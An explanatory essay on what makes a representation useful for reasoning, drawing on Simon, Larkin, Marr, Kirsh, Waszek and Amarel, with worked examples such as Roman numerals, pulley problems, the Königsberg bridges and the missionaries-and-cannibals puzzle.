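# What makes a representation useful for reasoning, and what it should make explicit or leave implicit

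## What a representation is, and why its form can matter

A representation is a structure that stands for something and that a person or machine uses to reason about it. Sentences, maps, diagrams, equations, database tables and patterns of activity in a neural network can all be representations. The same information can usually take several of these forms, and the choice often determines how hard a problem is to solve. Philosophers, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to explain why, but they disagree about what a good form provides and how much of a reasoner's knowledge it should make explicit.

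Anyone can check the effect by hand with numerals. The school method for multiplying 73 by 27 takes four products of single digits: 3 × 7, 7 × 7, 3 × 2 and 7 × 2. The positions of the digits determine how many zeros to add to each product, so the sum is 21 + 490 + 60 + 1,400, or 1,971.

The same two numbers in Roman numerals are LXXIII and XXVII. The first has six symbols and the second has five, so multiplying every symbol of one by every symbol of the other takes thirty small products. None of them is hard (X times X is C, L times X is D, and the most awkward, L times V, is CCL). Together they produce 32 symbols: two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is. These already add up to 1,971, but hardly anyone could see that by looking. The reader still has to trade five Is for a V, two Vs for an X and so on up the scale, until only MDCCCCLXXI remains, usually shortened to MCMLXXI.

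Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, use this same pair of numbers and call the difference a representational effect. They explain that a numeral has to encode both a count and the size of the units counted. In 447, the shape of the middle 4 gives the count and its position gives the size, tens, and the eye can separate shape from position. In Roman numerals, shape alone gives the size. Nothing about the shapes of X and C shows that C is worth ten X's, so the reader has to remember it. Arabic numerals have a drawback too, because 3, unlike III, doesn't show three of anything. Romans also had counting boards, which Zhang and Norman classify as marking powers of ten by position, so a Roman with a board presumably had much less trouble than the pen-and-paper exercise suggests.

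### Content, format, reader and task

The content of a representation is the information it carries, and its format is the way it encodes it. The numerals 73 and LXXIII have the same content but different formats. The reader is the person, program or network that uses the representation, with its own operations and limits. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, point out that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in the Roman alphabet will struggle with Russian transcribed into Roman letters. That person knows the language and the letters but has never practised the combination.

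How useful a representation is depends as much on the task as on the reader. A third format for whole numbers lists their prime factors. In this format, 27 is 3³ and 73, which is prime, is just 73. Their product is 3³ × 73, which takes no work to find and is clearly divisible by 9. Their sum is 100, or 2² × 5², which can't be read off from 3³ and 73. The factor format is much better than Arabic numerals for multiplying and testing divisibility, but close to useless for adding or comparing sizes.

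Information is explicit for a reader who can get it from a representation with little or no computation. It is implicit when the representation determines it but the reader has to compute it. For a reader of Arabic numerals, the fact that 73 contains seven tens is explicit, and the fact that 73 is prime is implicit. The vision scientist Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit. Knowledge is tacit when it is built into how a system works but not stated anywhere in the system. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly because of how engineers wired it, though nothing stored in it states that multiplication distributes over addition. Many schoolchildren who carry digits correctly have similarly tacit knowledge of arithmetic.

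### The same information at a different cost

Herbert Simon wanted to compare formats without first settling what representations mean, so he defined two kinds of equivalence. As Larkin and Simon state them, two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever follows quickly and easily from the explicit information in one also follows quickly and easily from the explicit information in the other.

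Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, illustrates the difference between informational and computational equivalence with a university that keeps its student files on paper, shelved by student number. Archivists can find a file quickly from its number however many students enrol, but when a student forgets the number, they have to go through the files one at a time. With 20,000 files, that takes about 10,000 looks on average. If the archivists sort the files by name instead, they can halve the range with each look and find any name in about fifteen. However, they can no longer add each new file at the end of the last shelf, and they sometimes have to shift whole rows to make room. The two arrangements are informationally equivalent because either can be rebuilt from the other, but they are not computationally equivalent because the same tasks take different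 amounts of work.

"Quickly and easily" depends on who is doing the inferring. Larkin and Simon accept this, so they define a representation as data structures together with the programs that work on them. They add that efficiency also depends on attention, meaning which part of the data the reader looks at next. Waszek takes this further by supposing that the archivists never move a file and instead write an alphabetical index of names and numbers. The administrators upstairs, who only ask for files and wait, could not tell this from a basement sorted by name. Waszek concludes that Simon's method compares representations together with a particular way of using them, not the representations in themselves. This is a real limit, but for many practical purposes we want to compare a format together with its use anyway.

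The definition of informational equivalence puts no limit on how long the reconstruction may take. Factoring 1,971 into 3³ × 73 takes about a minute. For a number with several hundred digits, multiplying the factors is still almost instant, but recovering them is hard enough that widely used encryption has relied on the difficulty. By the definition, the two formats are equivalent for numbers of any size.

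Simon also wanted to use these ideas to win an argument with researchers such as John McCarthy, who held that formal logic was the right language for AI programs and that solving a problem amounts to proving a theorem. Simon's own programs stored their data as networks of linked items, and in his autobiography, which Waszek quotes, he called the logicians "horribly wrong on both counts".

### What can a better form add?

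This may look like common sense, but two established bodies of theory, one about signals and one about logic, seem to imply that changing a representation's form adds nothing.

The result about signals is the data processing inequality. If Z comes from processing a signal X, and Y is what one wants to know, then

I(X; Y) ≥ I(Z; Y),

which means that no processing of X can increase the information it carries about Y. Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The consequence for decisions is just as strict. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probabilities, never becomes more accurate when someone cleans up or re-encodes its input first.

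People often re-encode signals to make them easier to use, even though this adds no information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares a text with its encrypted version. By the standard measure, both carry the same information about anything one might want to predict from the text, such as its topic, but any human reader or ordinary language-processing program will do far better with the plain version.

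Turgeman and Tirer show that changing the representation can help even a very good classifier if it has to learn from examples. In their setting, each item is a long list of measurements and belongs to one of two classes. The items in each class scatter evenly around a centre. The classifier estimates the two centres from its training examples and assigns each new item to the nearer one. With unlimited examples, it becomes the ideal classifier. With any finite number, equal for both classes, its estimated error falls if the measurements are first compressed in a way that keeps the whole distance between the centres and removes much of the scatter. For example, with 1,000 measurements per item, ten training examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 30%. Compressing to 100 dimensions lowers this to about 10%, compared with about 2%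 for the ideal classifier. Compression adds no information about the class, but it reduces the noise in the estimated centres. The improvement depends on choosing the right compression, which Turgeman and Tirer prove can be learned from enough unlabelled examples.

In logic, this problem is called the scandal of deduction, a name given by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators* (D'Agostino, 2014) traces it to a dilemma from Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, in which an argument is invalid if its premises don't contain its conclusion and tells us nothing new if they do, so no argument can be both valid and useful. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap later made the second half of the dilemma precise. They measured the information in a sentence by the possible situations it rules out, and the premises of a valid argument already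 rule out every situation that its conclusion does. Carl Hempel, whom Waszek quotes in *On the epistemic gain of dispensable applications of mathematics*, compared mathematics to a juice extractor, which can yield no more than the assumptions contain but may yield much more than anyone expected.

Hintikka's solution was to distinguish the information we actually have from the information that is only potentially available to us. He applied this distinction to the logic of "all", "some" and relations, where no general procedure can decide whether an argument is valid. He agreed that valid arguments in the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" carry no new information.

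*The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* argues that the scandal extends to propositional logic as well. There, one can test whether a conclusion follows by checking every combination of true and false for the basic sentences. But thirty basic sentences already make more than a billion combinations, and if the generally accepted conjecture that P ≠ NP is correct, no method avoids explosive growth in every case. So a person can hold the premises and have no feasible way to tell whether the conclusion follows.

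D'Agostino proposes measuring the effort it takes to get from premises to a conclusion by how deeply the reasoner must nest suppositions. For example, one premise might be that either the fuse has blown or the lamp is broken, and another that either the fuse has not blown or the lamp is broken. Neither premise settles the state of the fuse or the lamp. To conclude that the lamp is broken, the reasoner has to suppose that the fuse has blown, then suppose that it has not, and notice that the lamp is broken either way. D'Agostino calls such suppositions virtual information, because the reasoner uses information they do not have.

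*Two Puzzles About Computation* (Abramsky, 2014) recounts how an eminent physicist demanded to know how information could increase in a computation when Shannon's theory, the source of the data processing inequality, rules this out. Logic raises the same objection, since the program and its input together imply the output. Abramsky's answer is that computation turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which takes steps and workspace. A program is a description of a function from which one can work out the outputs mechanically. Someone who has the expression 73 × 27 and knows the school method of multiplication already knows the product implicitly, and knows it explicitly once they have the numeral 1,971.

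Abramsky regards this as a starting point rather than a finished theory. In Abramsky's view, explaining the gain purely by the difficulty of the computation would leave unexplained what the computation does for us. Part of what it does is discard information, since a long calculation ends in a short answer and the user is usually glad to lose the rest. The gain also depends on which form the user wants. Multiplying 3 × 5 to get 15 and factoring 15 are both natural computations, and each looks like a gain to someone who wanted its result. Abramsky leaves open whether any measure of the gain is independent of the user.

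### Five views and the questions between them

There are five broad, competing views of what a good form provides. One, which Simon and Marr both helped to shape, is that it makes the information a task needs easy to find and use. Another is that it leaves out whatever the problem does not depend on. Waszek similarly suggests that mathematics helps by restricting what people can express, and so where they direct their attention. Many who study diagrams look for forms whose structure makes a consequence appear as soon as someone enters the premises. McCarthy and his followers hold that a system should state its knowledge explicitly, in a general language that works for any subject. Their opponents reply that much knowledge is better left implicit, in a person's skills or in the learned connections of a network.

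These views differ on whether a representation's form or its reader makes information explicit, and on why some forms help people more than equivalent ones. They lead to different advice on whether learning systems benefit from explicit structure and written-out steps, and whether one representation can serve many tasks. They also differ on whether a better form has any benefit beyond saving effort.

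## The view that a good representation makes needed information cheap to use

Simon, Larkin and Marr thought that a representation is good when its reader can find, recognise and combine the facts a task needs with little effort. In the strongest form of this view, ease of use fully explains why form matters. A diagram can be better than the sentences it replaces without containing more information, and people can benefit from it without a special pictorial way of thinking. If two forms have the same content and their readers have the same knowledge, the better form is the one that takes fewer steps to use.

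Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978) compares three ways to answer a geometry question. ABCD is a rectangle with AB twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB, and F is the midpoint of CD. Does the line EF cross the diagonal AC inside the rectangle? One could write the facts as sentences, add the axioms of geometry and prove that the lines cross. One could also use coordinates, with D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), so that EF is x = 1, the diagonal is y = 1 − x/2, and they cross at (1, ½). Or one could draw the rectangle and look. Simon expects the drawing to take most people the least work and the proof the most.

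Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a representation into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the relevant entries, recognition means matching them to the conditions of a rule the reader knows, and inference means applying the rule and recording the new fact.

### The pulley problem

In Larkin and Simon's first problem, a rope runs over pulley A, with one weight on its left end and a second on its right. Pulley A hangs from the left end of another rope, which goes up over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B also hangs from the ceiling. A short rope joins pulley C to the second weight, so pulley C and the first rope hold up that weight together. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing and move without friction. If everything balances, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

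Four rules are enough to solve it:

- If a weight hangs from a single rope, the rope's tension equals the weight.
- A rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley.
- A rope that holds up a pulley, or hangs from one, carries the sum of the tensions on the pulley's two sides.
- If a weight hangs from exactly two ropes, it equals the sum of their tensions.

Larkin and Simon turn the problem into a list of 25 short entries, such as "the first weight hangs from rope p", and set the first weight to 1. They have the solver start with any results it has just added, and otherwise read down the list from where it last found something useful. If a rule requires that something be absent, such as another rope, the solver has to read the whole list. The solution takes seven steps.

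| Step | What the solver works out | Entries examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left side of the first rope carries 1 | 25 |
| 2 | The right side of the first rope carries 1 | 7 |
| 3 | The second rope carries 2 where it holds up pulley A | 20 |
| 4 | The second rope carries 2 between pulleys B and C | 19 |
| 5 | The second rope carries 2 between pulley C and the ceiling | 14 |
| 6 | The short rope below pulley C carries 4 | 22 |
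| 7 | The second weight is 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |
| Total | | 138 |

The physics is easy, and nearly all the effort goes into looking things up. Steps 1 and 7 take 56 of the 138 examinations because in both the solver must check that no other rope holds the weight.

For the diagram, Larkin and Simon keep the same four rules but replace the names of objects with places, lettered a to m. When the solver attends to a place, it gets everything recorded there at once, and it can then move to any neighbouring place, with never more than two to choose from. On three of the seven steps it might try a rule while one of the tensions is still unknown, but it notices this immediately. It can now check that no other rope holds a weight by looking once at the weight. Larkin and Simon give no total to compare with 138, but the saving is clearly large.

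The count for the pulley problem shows the value of keeping facts together when a reader uses them together, which is a slightly different conclusion from the one in Larkin and Simon's title. The "diagram" in their model is also a list of entries, almost word for word the same as the first list, and the main change is in how the solver moves its attention. Larkin and Simon accept that a list with an index would be easier to search, and Waszek notes that a table or a network of links could do the same job as their diagram. A sketch keeps related facts together without anyone having to plan it. The comparison leaves out the work of making the sketch, but everyone Larkin and Simon watched drew one, so people at least seem to find it worth the effort.

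### The geometry problem

The second problem is harder to explain as a matter of indexing. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and cross each other between the parallels. One of them cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles this makes are congruent, meaning they have the same size and shape.

The proof uses rules from school geometry about equal angles and equal sides. For example, when a line crosses two parallels, the alternate interior angles (those between the parallels, one at each crossing, on opposite sides of the line) are equal. But the problem never mentions an angle, and it mentions triangles only in the statement to prove, so a solver working from the sentences has nothing to apply the rules to.

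Larkin and Simon wrote a program that first works out what someone looking at a drawing would see. For each line, it picks a point off the line and calls that point's side side 1. Every other point goes on side 2 if a segment joining it to the chosen point would cross the line, and on side 1 if not. The program can then define an angle as a corner together with one side of each of two lines. In the version they ran, the problem began with 15 entries. The program took 41 steps and added 78 entries to establish the points, segments, angles and triangles. After that, it needed only five steps and ten more entries to do the geometry.

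Drawing the four lines produces those angles without further work. Later writers on diagrams called this a "free ride". Larkin and Simon assume that drawing and looking at the diagram supply all of this at "essentially zero cost", and conclude that recognition is the main advantage of a diagram in this problem.

A drawing can also reduce search. Finding one entry in a written list of 48 means checking about 24 entries on average, so matching a rule with ten conditions takes about 240 checks. If the ten conditions sit at two places in a drawing, two searches of about 24 checks each are enough, for a total of about 48.

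Diagrams can have these advantages even when the subject has nothing to do with space. Larkin and Simon use the economist's graph of supply and demand, with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal. If the maker pays a tax of k dollars per item, the supply line moves up by k. The graph shows that the crossing point moves up by less than k and to the left, so buyers pay part of the tax and buy less. Larkin and Simon recommend deriving this without the graph as an exercise. For straight lines, let demand be p = a − bq and supply be p = c + dq. The tax then raises the price by kb/(b + d) and cuts the quantity by k/(b + d). The algebra takes longer but gives the exact amounts, whereas the graph gives only the directions unless someone draws it to scale. Which is easier to use depends on whether the reader needs the numbers.

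### Why inference changed least

The geometry proof takes four inferences from either form, though the program also made a fifth that the proof doesn't need. The pulley problem takes seven from either form. Larkin and Simon say this follows largely from how they set up the comparison. They gave both solvers equivalent rules, so each had to draw the same conclusions. A study that let people use whatever methods came naturally with each form might find larger differences in inference.

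Larkin and Simon argue that inference takes less work with more powerful rules, which can help with any form of representation. For example, an expert uses the rule that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley without deriving it from Newton's laws each time. They also give an example from logic. Suppose a program has stored the statements xy and "xy implies yx". If its only rule is the general one that B follows from A and "A implies B", it has to find both statements and match them before it can write down yx. If it has a rule that turns xy directly into yx, it needs only the first statement. Larkin and Simon think that the reasoning people call intuitive often uses special rules of this kind in place of stated principles. This was part of Simon's case against the logicians, whose systems stored knowledge as statements and relied on a few general rules to use it.

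### What each form pushes back

Writing numbers as prime factors makes them easy to multiply but hard to add. Marr argued that every representation involves a similar trade-off, because it makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. In decimal, it is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten but harder to see that 1024 is a power of two. In binary, 1024 is 10000000000, which is obviously a power of two, but 1000 is 1111101000, which is not obviously a power of ten.

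Marr describes how computer engineers faced this trade-off. Electronic circuits handle binary more easily, but people enter numbers and read answers in decimal. Engineers can convert the numbers to binary, calculate and convert back, or they can use less efficient circuits that work in decimal throughout. Marr reports that general-purpose computers mostly converted, while pocket calculators and business machines mostly stayed in decimal. He doesn't explain the difference, but presumably a calculator does so little with each number that converting would rarely save work overall. The form that makes a calculation easiest can therefore be the wrong choice once the work of conversion is included.

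Marr advised settling what a system has to compute, and why, before choosing a representation. A shop's cash register should add prices because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing and the order of the items shouldn't change the bill. These requirements are the same in any numeral system, and they can help in choosing which system to use.

Marr also claimed that Roman numerals were a key reason the Romans failed to develop mathematics. This is less convincing, because the Romans could calculate on counting boards.

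### Writing and sketching

Larkin and Simon compared finished representations, but people usually build theirs as they go. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, asks why people make them at all. Most people who read that the median to the longest side of a right-angled triangle is half as long as that side will start to sketch it, even though the sketch can't give them any new information.

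Kirsh's first answer is that people do each part of their thinking wherever it takes the least effort, in the head or on the page. This idea comes partly from Russell, Stefik and colleagues' *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), a study of how people make sense of large bodies of data. They found that analysts choose and change representations so that the operations in their task take less effort, and they thought people generally underrate how much such changes can achieve. Kirsh adds that coordinating what is in the head with what is on the page also takes effort, as when people turn a map to match the street or keep a finger on their place in a recipe.

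Writing makes inference easier partly by letting people replace one expression with a more explicit one, such as √2209 with 47. To solve x² + 6x = 7, one can rewrite x² + 6x as (x + 3)² − 9. The equation then becomes (x + 3)² = 16, so x is 1 or −7. Few people could do a long series of such substitutions in their heads, because they would have to remember every intermediate expression instead of reading it off the page.

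People can also rearrange things outside the head. Players of the video game Tetris often turn a falling piece on the screen instead of imagining it turned, because this is slightly faster. They sometimes turn it too far, but they still benefit overall.

Kirsh doesn't think saving effort fully explains why representations help. Someone doing a jigsaw in their head can lose track of the rest of the picture through the effort of imagining a move, while on a table twenty assembled pieces are as stable as ten. Kirsh also describes two sheets of random dots that differ only by a rotation of four degrees. Hardly anyone can see the relation until one sheet lies on top of the other.

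A defender of this view could say that these operations take too much effort to do in the head. Kirsh partly accepts this, because people who play chess blindfolded or find large square roots without paper show how hard it is to prove that the mind can't do something. Kirsh therefore looks for processes so complex that no description of them is simpler than the process itself, and argues that we can only run them, or something physically like them, and watch. One of Kirsh's examples, a mechanical model of the solar system called an orrery, is a poor one because its gears fix the planets' motions in advance and gravity plays no part, while astronomers predict real planetary positions well by calculation. The jigsaw and the dots are better evidence, but they show a limit of human memory and imagery, which is the kind of limit the defender already relies on.

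### Readers who lack the rules

Larkin and Simon end their paper by cautioning that diagrams are useful only to people who know how to make inferences from them. They use this to explain why students refuse to draw diagrams, a common complaint among physics teachers. A student who has no rules for inferring physics from a diagram gains very little by drawing one.

Such students may also draw the wrong picture. Physicists use a free-body diagram, which shows one object and all the forces on it, so everything needed for one equation is in one place. Novices often include a force that acts on a different object. Their drawing looks much like the expert's, but it no longer groups the facts usefully.

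Experts can also see more in the same drawing. In chess, an open file is a column of empty squares running from a player's own side towards the opponent's. Anyone can see that each square is empty, but experienced players see the file. Larkin and Simon left alternate interior angles out of the list of things everyone sees in their geometry drawing, because they weren't sure everyone sees them. Waszek points out that people with a lot of training in geometry see these angles easily, so an accurate model of an expert using the drawing would differ from one of a beginner.

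This weakens the practical advice people often take from the explanation, since a teacher who introduces a new kind of diagram also has to teach the rules for reading it. The explanation itself is unaffected, because it always included the reader's rules.

### Can "cheap" be specified in advance?

This explanation can become circular. If we infer that a drawing makes information easy to use only from the fact that people solve a problem faster with it, we explain nothing by saying they were faster because the information was easy to use.

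Larkin and Simon's pulley count isn't circular, because they state how the solver moves through the list and count each entry it examines. Anyone can repeat the count, or object to their rule for reading the list and try another. The count also doesn't need to be measured in seconds, because Simon's looser definition of computational equivalence ignores differences by a constant factor, such as when one of two similar computers does every operation faster than the other.

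The objection is harder to answer for the geometry example. The biggest saving in work there comes from assuming that vision finds angles and triangles without any work, an assumption made because people obviously find them easily. Waszek describes the method as guessing what a drawing lets people do quickly, then designing a data structure that makes the same operations fast. That can be a reasonable model of what people do, but it doesn't predict which drawings will help them.

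One solution is to use one task to estimate how much effort an operation takes, then use that estimate to predict performance on another task. Simon describes a program by Baylor that came close to this. It answers questions about imagined blocks. For example, suppose a three-inch cube has one face painted red and two opposite faces next to it painted blue, and is then cut into one-inch cubes. How many small cubes have exactly one red and one blue side? (The answer is six.) On somewhat harder questions, the program made mistakes similar to those people typically make. Simon took this as modest support for the idea that people store such images as networks of linked items. The similar mistakes are better evidence than ease alone, because nobody had to assume them in advance.

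Another way is to fix a simple cost before looking at any behaviour. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) does this for planning, where a person may consider only part of a situation. The value of a simplified picture c is

V(c) = U(c) − |c|,

where U(c) measures how well the plan based on c turns out, and |c| is the number of effects in the situation that the picture includes. This cost is crude, since it treats every effect as equally hard to think about. However, it doesn't depend on which picture people turn out to use, so their choices can prove it wrong.

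Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2023), in *How to (re)represent it?*, describe a framework that AI systems could use to recommend a representation to a person. In their account, an effective representation has to express the necessary information, support the task and suit the user's abilities. A recommender therefore needs information about both the problem and the person to predict which representation will be easy to use.

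People who are still solving a problem are in a worse position, because they can't know how much work remains. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, treats this as a decision under uncertainty. A problem has a lowest possible cost, given the concepts and notations the solver already has, but the solver discovers it only by trying. Each step uses some effort and makes some progress. When progress per unit of effort stays low for a long time, the solver has reason to look for a new representation. Changing is worthwhile when

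E[D(r) + K(r)] < E[S].

Here D(r) is the effort needed to discover a new representation r, K(r) is the least effort needed to solve the problem with r, and S is the remaining effort needed if one carries on as before. E denotes an expected value.

Aenugu's examples include John Napier, who complained in 1614 that long multiplications were tedious and invented logarithms to avoid them. In the modern base-ten version, you can multiply 73 by 27 by adding their logarithms, 1.8633 and 1.4314, to get 3.2947, which a table converts back to 1,971. Making the table is rarely worthwhile for a single product, but the same table serves for every later one, and Aenugu counts such reuse as part of a representation's value.

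The difficulty is estimating D(r) and K(r) for an idea that nobody has had yet. Tedium is evidence that the present method takes a lot of work, but not that an easier one exists. Aenugu leaves open how people come up with candidates and takes the examples from successful episodes in the history of mathematics. These show that frustration sometimes comes before a better notation, but not how often people gave up a workable method, looked for a better one and found nothing.

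## The view that a good representation leaves out what the problem does not need

Removing something from a representation can sometimes improve it. Waszek, building on the work of the philosopher Ken Manders, argues that mathematics often helps in this way. When a notation cannot express some feature of a problem, people reasoning in it stop attending to that feature and have fewer statements to consider at each step. Waszek calls this expressive restriction.

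A notation that can express fewer statements can shorten the search for a solution. Suppose a solution takes four steps and the solver could write any of ten statements at each step. A solver who tries every combination may have to check 10⁴, or 10,000. If a new notation can express only five of the ten statements, at most 5⁴, or 625, combinations remain. Even a solver with no insight benefits, as long as the solution is still among them.

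For Waszek, the benefit is that solutions become easier to find, though not necessarily shorter or easier to check. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, with methods from calculus. The later proof by Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg avoids those methods and is quite short, but it is more intricate and was probably harder to discover. Hunt, another philosopher, thinks the deeper benefit is learning what a solution depends on.

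Simon compared representations with the same content. If a representation leaves facts out, nobody can rebuild the original from it. Leaving facts out can save more work than rearranging them, but it adds the risk that a missing fact will turn out to matter.

### The bridges of Königsberg

In the eighteenth century, the Prussian city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting two islands and the two banks of a river. People wondered whether anyone could walk through the city and cross each bridge exactly once, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could.

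Euler labelled the four areas of land A, B, C and D. Two bridges joined A to B, two joined A to C, and one each joined A to D, B to D and C to D. He labelled the bridges with small letters, so a walk that starts in A, takes bridge a to B and then bridge f to D is AaBfD. This notation leaves out the streets, so we cannot ask whether AaBfD goes along the Steindamm, a main street.

Euler then dropped the small letters too, so the walk became ABD. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) explains in its account of Euler's paper that it doesn't matter which of the two bridges between A and B a walker takes first. Any string of capital letters that solved the puzzle would stand for four different walks, because the walker could cross the two A–B bridges in either order, and likewise the two A–C bridges.

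Now we only need to count letters. A walk has one more letter than crossings, so a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges once has eight letters. Each appearance of a letter accounts for at most two crossings, one into the area and one out of it. Five bridges lead to A, so A has to appear at least three times. Three bridges lead to each of B, C and D, so each has to appear at least twice. The walk would need at least 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 letters, but it has only eight.

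Textbooks now usually draw the puzzle as four dots joined by seven lines. Like Euler's letters, this drawing omits the streets, but Waszek points out that the two also leave out different things. The drawing shows every bridge but no walks, while the letters represent walks without specifying which bridges they use.

Waszek also warns that Euler's published paper doesn't show how he found the answer. Euler may have solved the puzzle first and designed the notation afterwards, to present the puzzle as one example of a general kind of problem. The case therefore shows how leaving things out could help a solver, but it is weak evidence that doing so helped Euler.

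### Algebra in geometry

Early in the seventeenth century, Albert Girard and René Descartes used algebra to solve problems about figures. They wrote an equation that the unknown length would have to satisfy, solved it, and then returned to the figure. For example, suppose we want to construct a rectangle that has the same area as a square of side 4 and is 6 longer than it is wide. If the width is x, then

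x(x + 6) = 16.

This is the same as (x + 3)² = 3² + 4², so x = √(3² + 4²) − 3 = 2. We can use the expression with the square root to construct x by drawing a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 3 and 4, and taking 3 off the longest side.

The equation leaves out where the square is and whether the rectangle touches it. Following Manders, Waszek says that only relations between lengths remain, which greatly reduces the number of possible steps. In a harder problem, the solver might also replace a complicated coefficient with a single letter to focus on the general form of the equation. Position matters again at the end, when the solver has to draw the answer.

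The answer can be awkward to interpret. The equation above has a second solution, x = −8, which would give the rectangle sides of −8 and −2. Girard and Descartes noticed that they could consistently read negative solutions as lengths in the opposite direction, although they had set up their equations with ordinary lengths. Fully explaining why this works requires a geometry in which lengths have directions from the start.

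Descartes still thought that a solution needed a construction and a geometrical proof that the construction was correct. He often said that the purpose of the algebra was to find the construction. Once the construction was proved correct, the algebra wasn't needed to justify the answer.

Manders also suggested that mathematicians can restrict what they express by adding new objects. In the real numbers, a is less than or equal to b exactly when b − a is the square of some number, so addition and multiplication are enough to express order. If we add a square root of −1, we get the complex numbers, where every number is a square, so this way of expressing order no longer works. Waszek finds the suggestion tantalising, but leaves open how much of mathematics restriction can explain.

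### Reusing methods from elsewhere

A simpler explanation of why algebra helped with geometry is that Arabic and Renaissance mathematicians had already worked out how to solve many equations about numbers, so turning a geometry problem into an equation made those methods available. Waszek calls this the "pre-existing highway effect" and compares it to someone hacking through a forest beside a river who crosses over to use a highway on the other side. The land there is no easier to travel through, but somebody has already built a road.

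The effect also appears in the bridge puzzle. Someone who has studied graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them, knows that a connected network has a route along every line exactly once only if at most two of its points have an odd number of lines. In Königsberg, all four areas have an odd number of bridges, so that person can see immediately that no such route exists.

But Euler had no graph theory to reuse. According to the Mathematical Association in Britain, he remarked that geometry, algebra and "even the art of counting" were not enough to solve the puzzle. Waszek concludes that reuse can't explain why a notation helps when someone invents it for the problem at hand.

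This shows that reuse is only part of the explanation, but the two explanations are hard to separate even here. Once a walk is written as a string of letters, the rest is ordinary counting, which Euler had known since childhood. Leaving out the streets and bridges may have helped mostly by exposing a problem that a familiar method could solve. Waszek relies on many mathematicians' reports that a new tool made solutions easier to find, and acknowledges that it isn't clear how to measure this.

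### Missionaries and cannibals

One can count the situations a computer program might have to search. Amarel (1968) does this for a well-known puzzle in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*. Three missionaries and three cannibals need to cross a river in a boat that holds one or two people. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber, on either bank or in the boat. The puzzle is to get everyone across safely.

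The rules depend only on how many missionaries and cannibals are in each place, not on which individuals they are, so Amarel records only the number of missionaries on the starting bank, the number of cannibals there, and 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. Ignoring the time people spend in the boat, there are 2(N + 1)² such arrangements for N missionaries and N cannibals, or 32 when N is 3. Listing which bank each of the six people and the boat is on would give 2⁷ = 128 arrangements.

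Only 20 of the 32 states are safe. In a safe state, either all the missionaries are on one bank, or each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. There are ten ways to divide the people like this, and the boat can be on either side. Legal crossings can reach only 16 of these 20 states, one of them only if a cannibal rows back after everyone has crossed. Two of the unreachable states have the boat on an empty bank. The other two have all the missionaries on one bank with the boat and all the cannibals on the other. To reach them, the boat's last trip would have had to bring one or two missionaries from a bank where three cannibals already outnumbered them.

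The shortest solutions take eleven crossings. One of them is

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000.

At the sixth crossing, from 110 to 221, a missionary and a cannibal go back together. Amarel says people often get stuck here because the move looks like a step backwards, although the only alternative is to undo the previous crossing.

Amarel had already simplified the puzzle before he started counting people. He proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too, so the solver can ignore the rule about the boat. This is obvious for a boat with two seats, since it takes at least two cannibals to outnumber one missionary, but the proof covers boats of any size. Without that rule, the solver can treat loading, rowing and unloading as one move and skip the arrangements in between.

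Once he has the three numbers, Amarel notices that a solution run backwards, with the banks swapped, is also a solution. Subtracting each number in an arrangement from the matching number in 331 gives its mirror image, so 310 becomes 021. A program therefore only has to search forward for five crossings, which bring it to 110. One more crossing leads to 221, the mirror image of 110, and the rest of the solution repeats the first five crossings in reverse order.

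He also draws the arrangements as a square grid, with the number of missionaries on one axis and the number of cannibals on the other. The safe squares form a Z, and a solution moves across it, usually two steps forward and one step back. Amarel reports that people found the puzzle substantially easier in this form, but gives no figures.

The last reformulation combines crossings into longer moves, such as sliding along one bar of the Z or jumping from a bar to the diagonal. Amarel shows how much this helps on a larger problem, in which nine missionaries and one cannibal on one bank want to change places with eight cannibals on the other, using a boat with four seats. The earlier formula gives 200 arrangements, but the new formulation needs at most nine. The best plan takes three long moves, of six, five and four crossings.

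The grid and the longer moves are harder to explain as omissions. The grid makes a pattern visible, and "slide along the bar" adds an expression that wasn't in the puzzle. That move lets the solver ignore most arrangements, but only after someone has discovered it. Removing statements from a notation can even make a search longer. In the earlier example, going from ten possible statements to five reduced 10,000 combinations to 625. If the solution then took six steps instead of four, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the original 10,000.

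### What people leave out when they plan

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Mark Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify problems this way on their own. Their formula, given earlier, scores a simplified representation by how well its plan works in the real situation, minus the size of the representation. For example, someone planning to move a coffee table might think about how the table slides but forget the couch, and then back into it.

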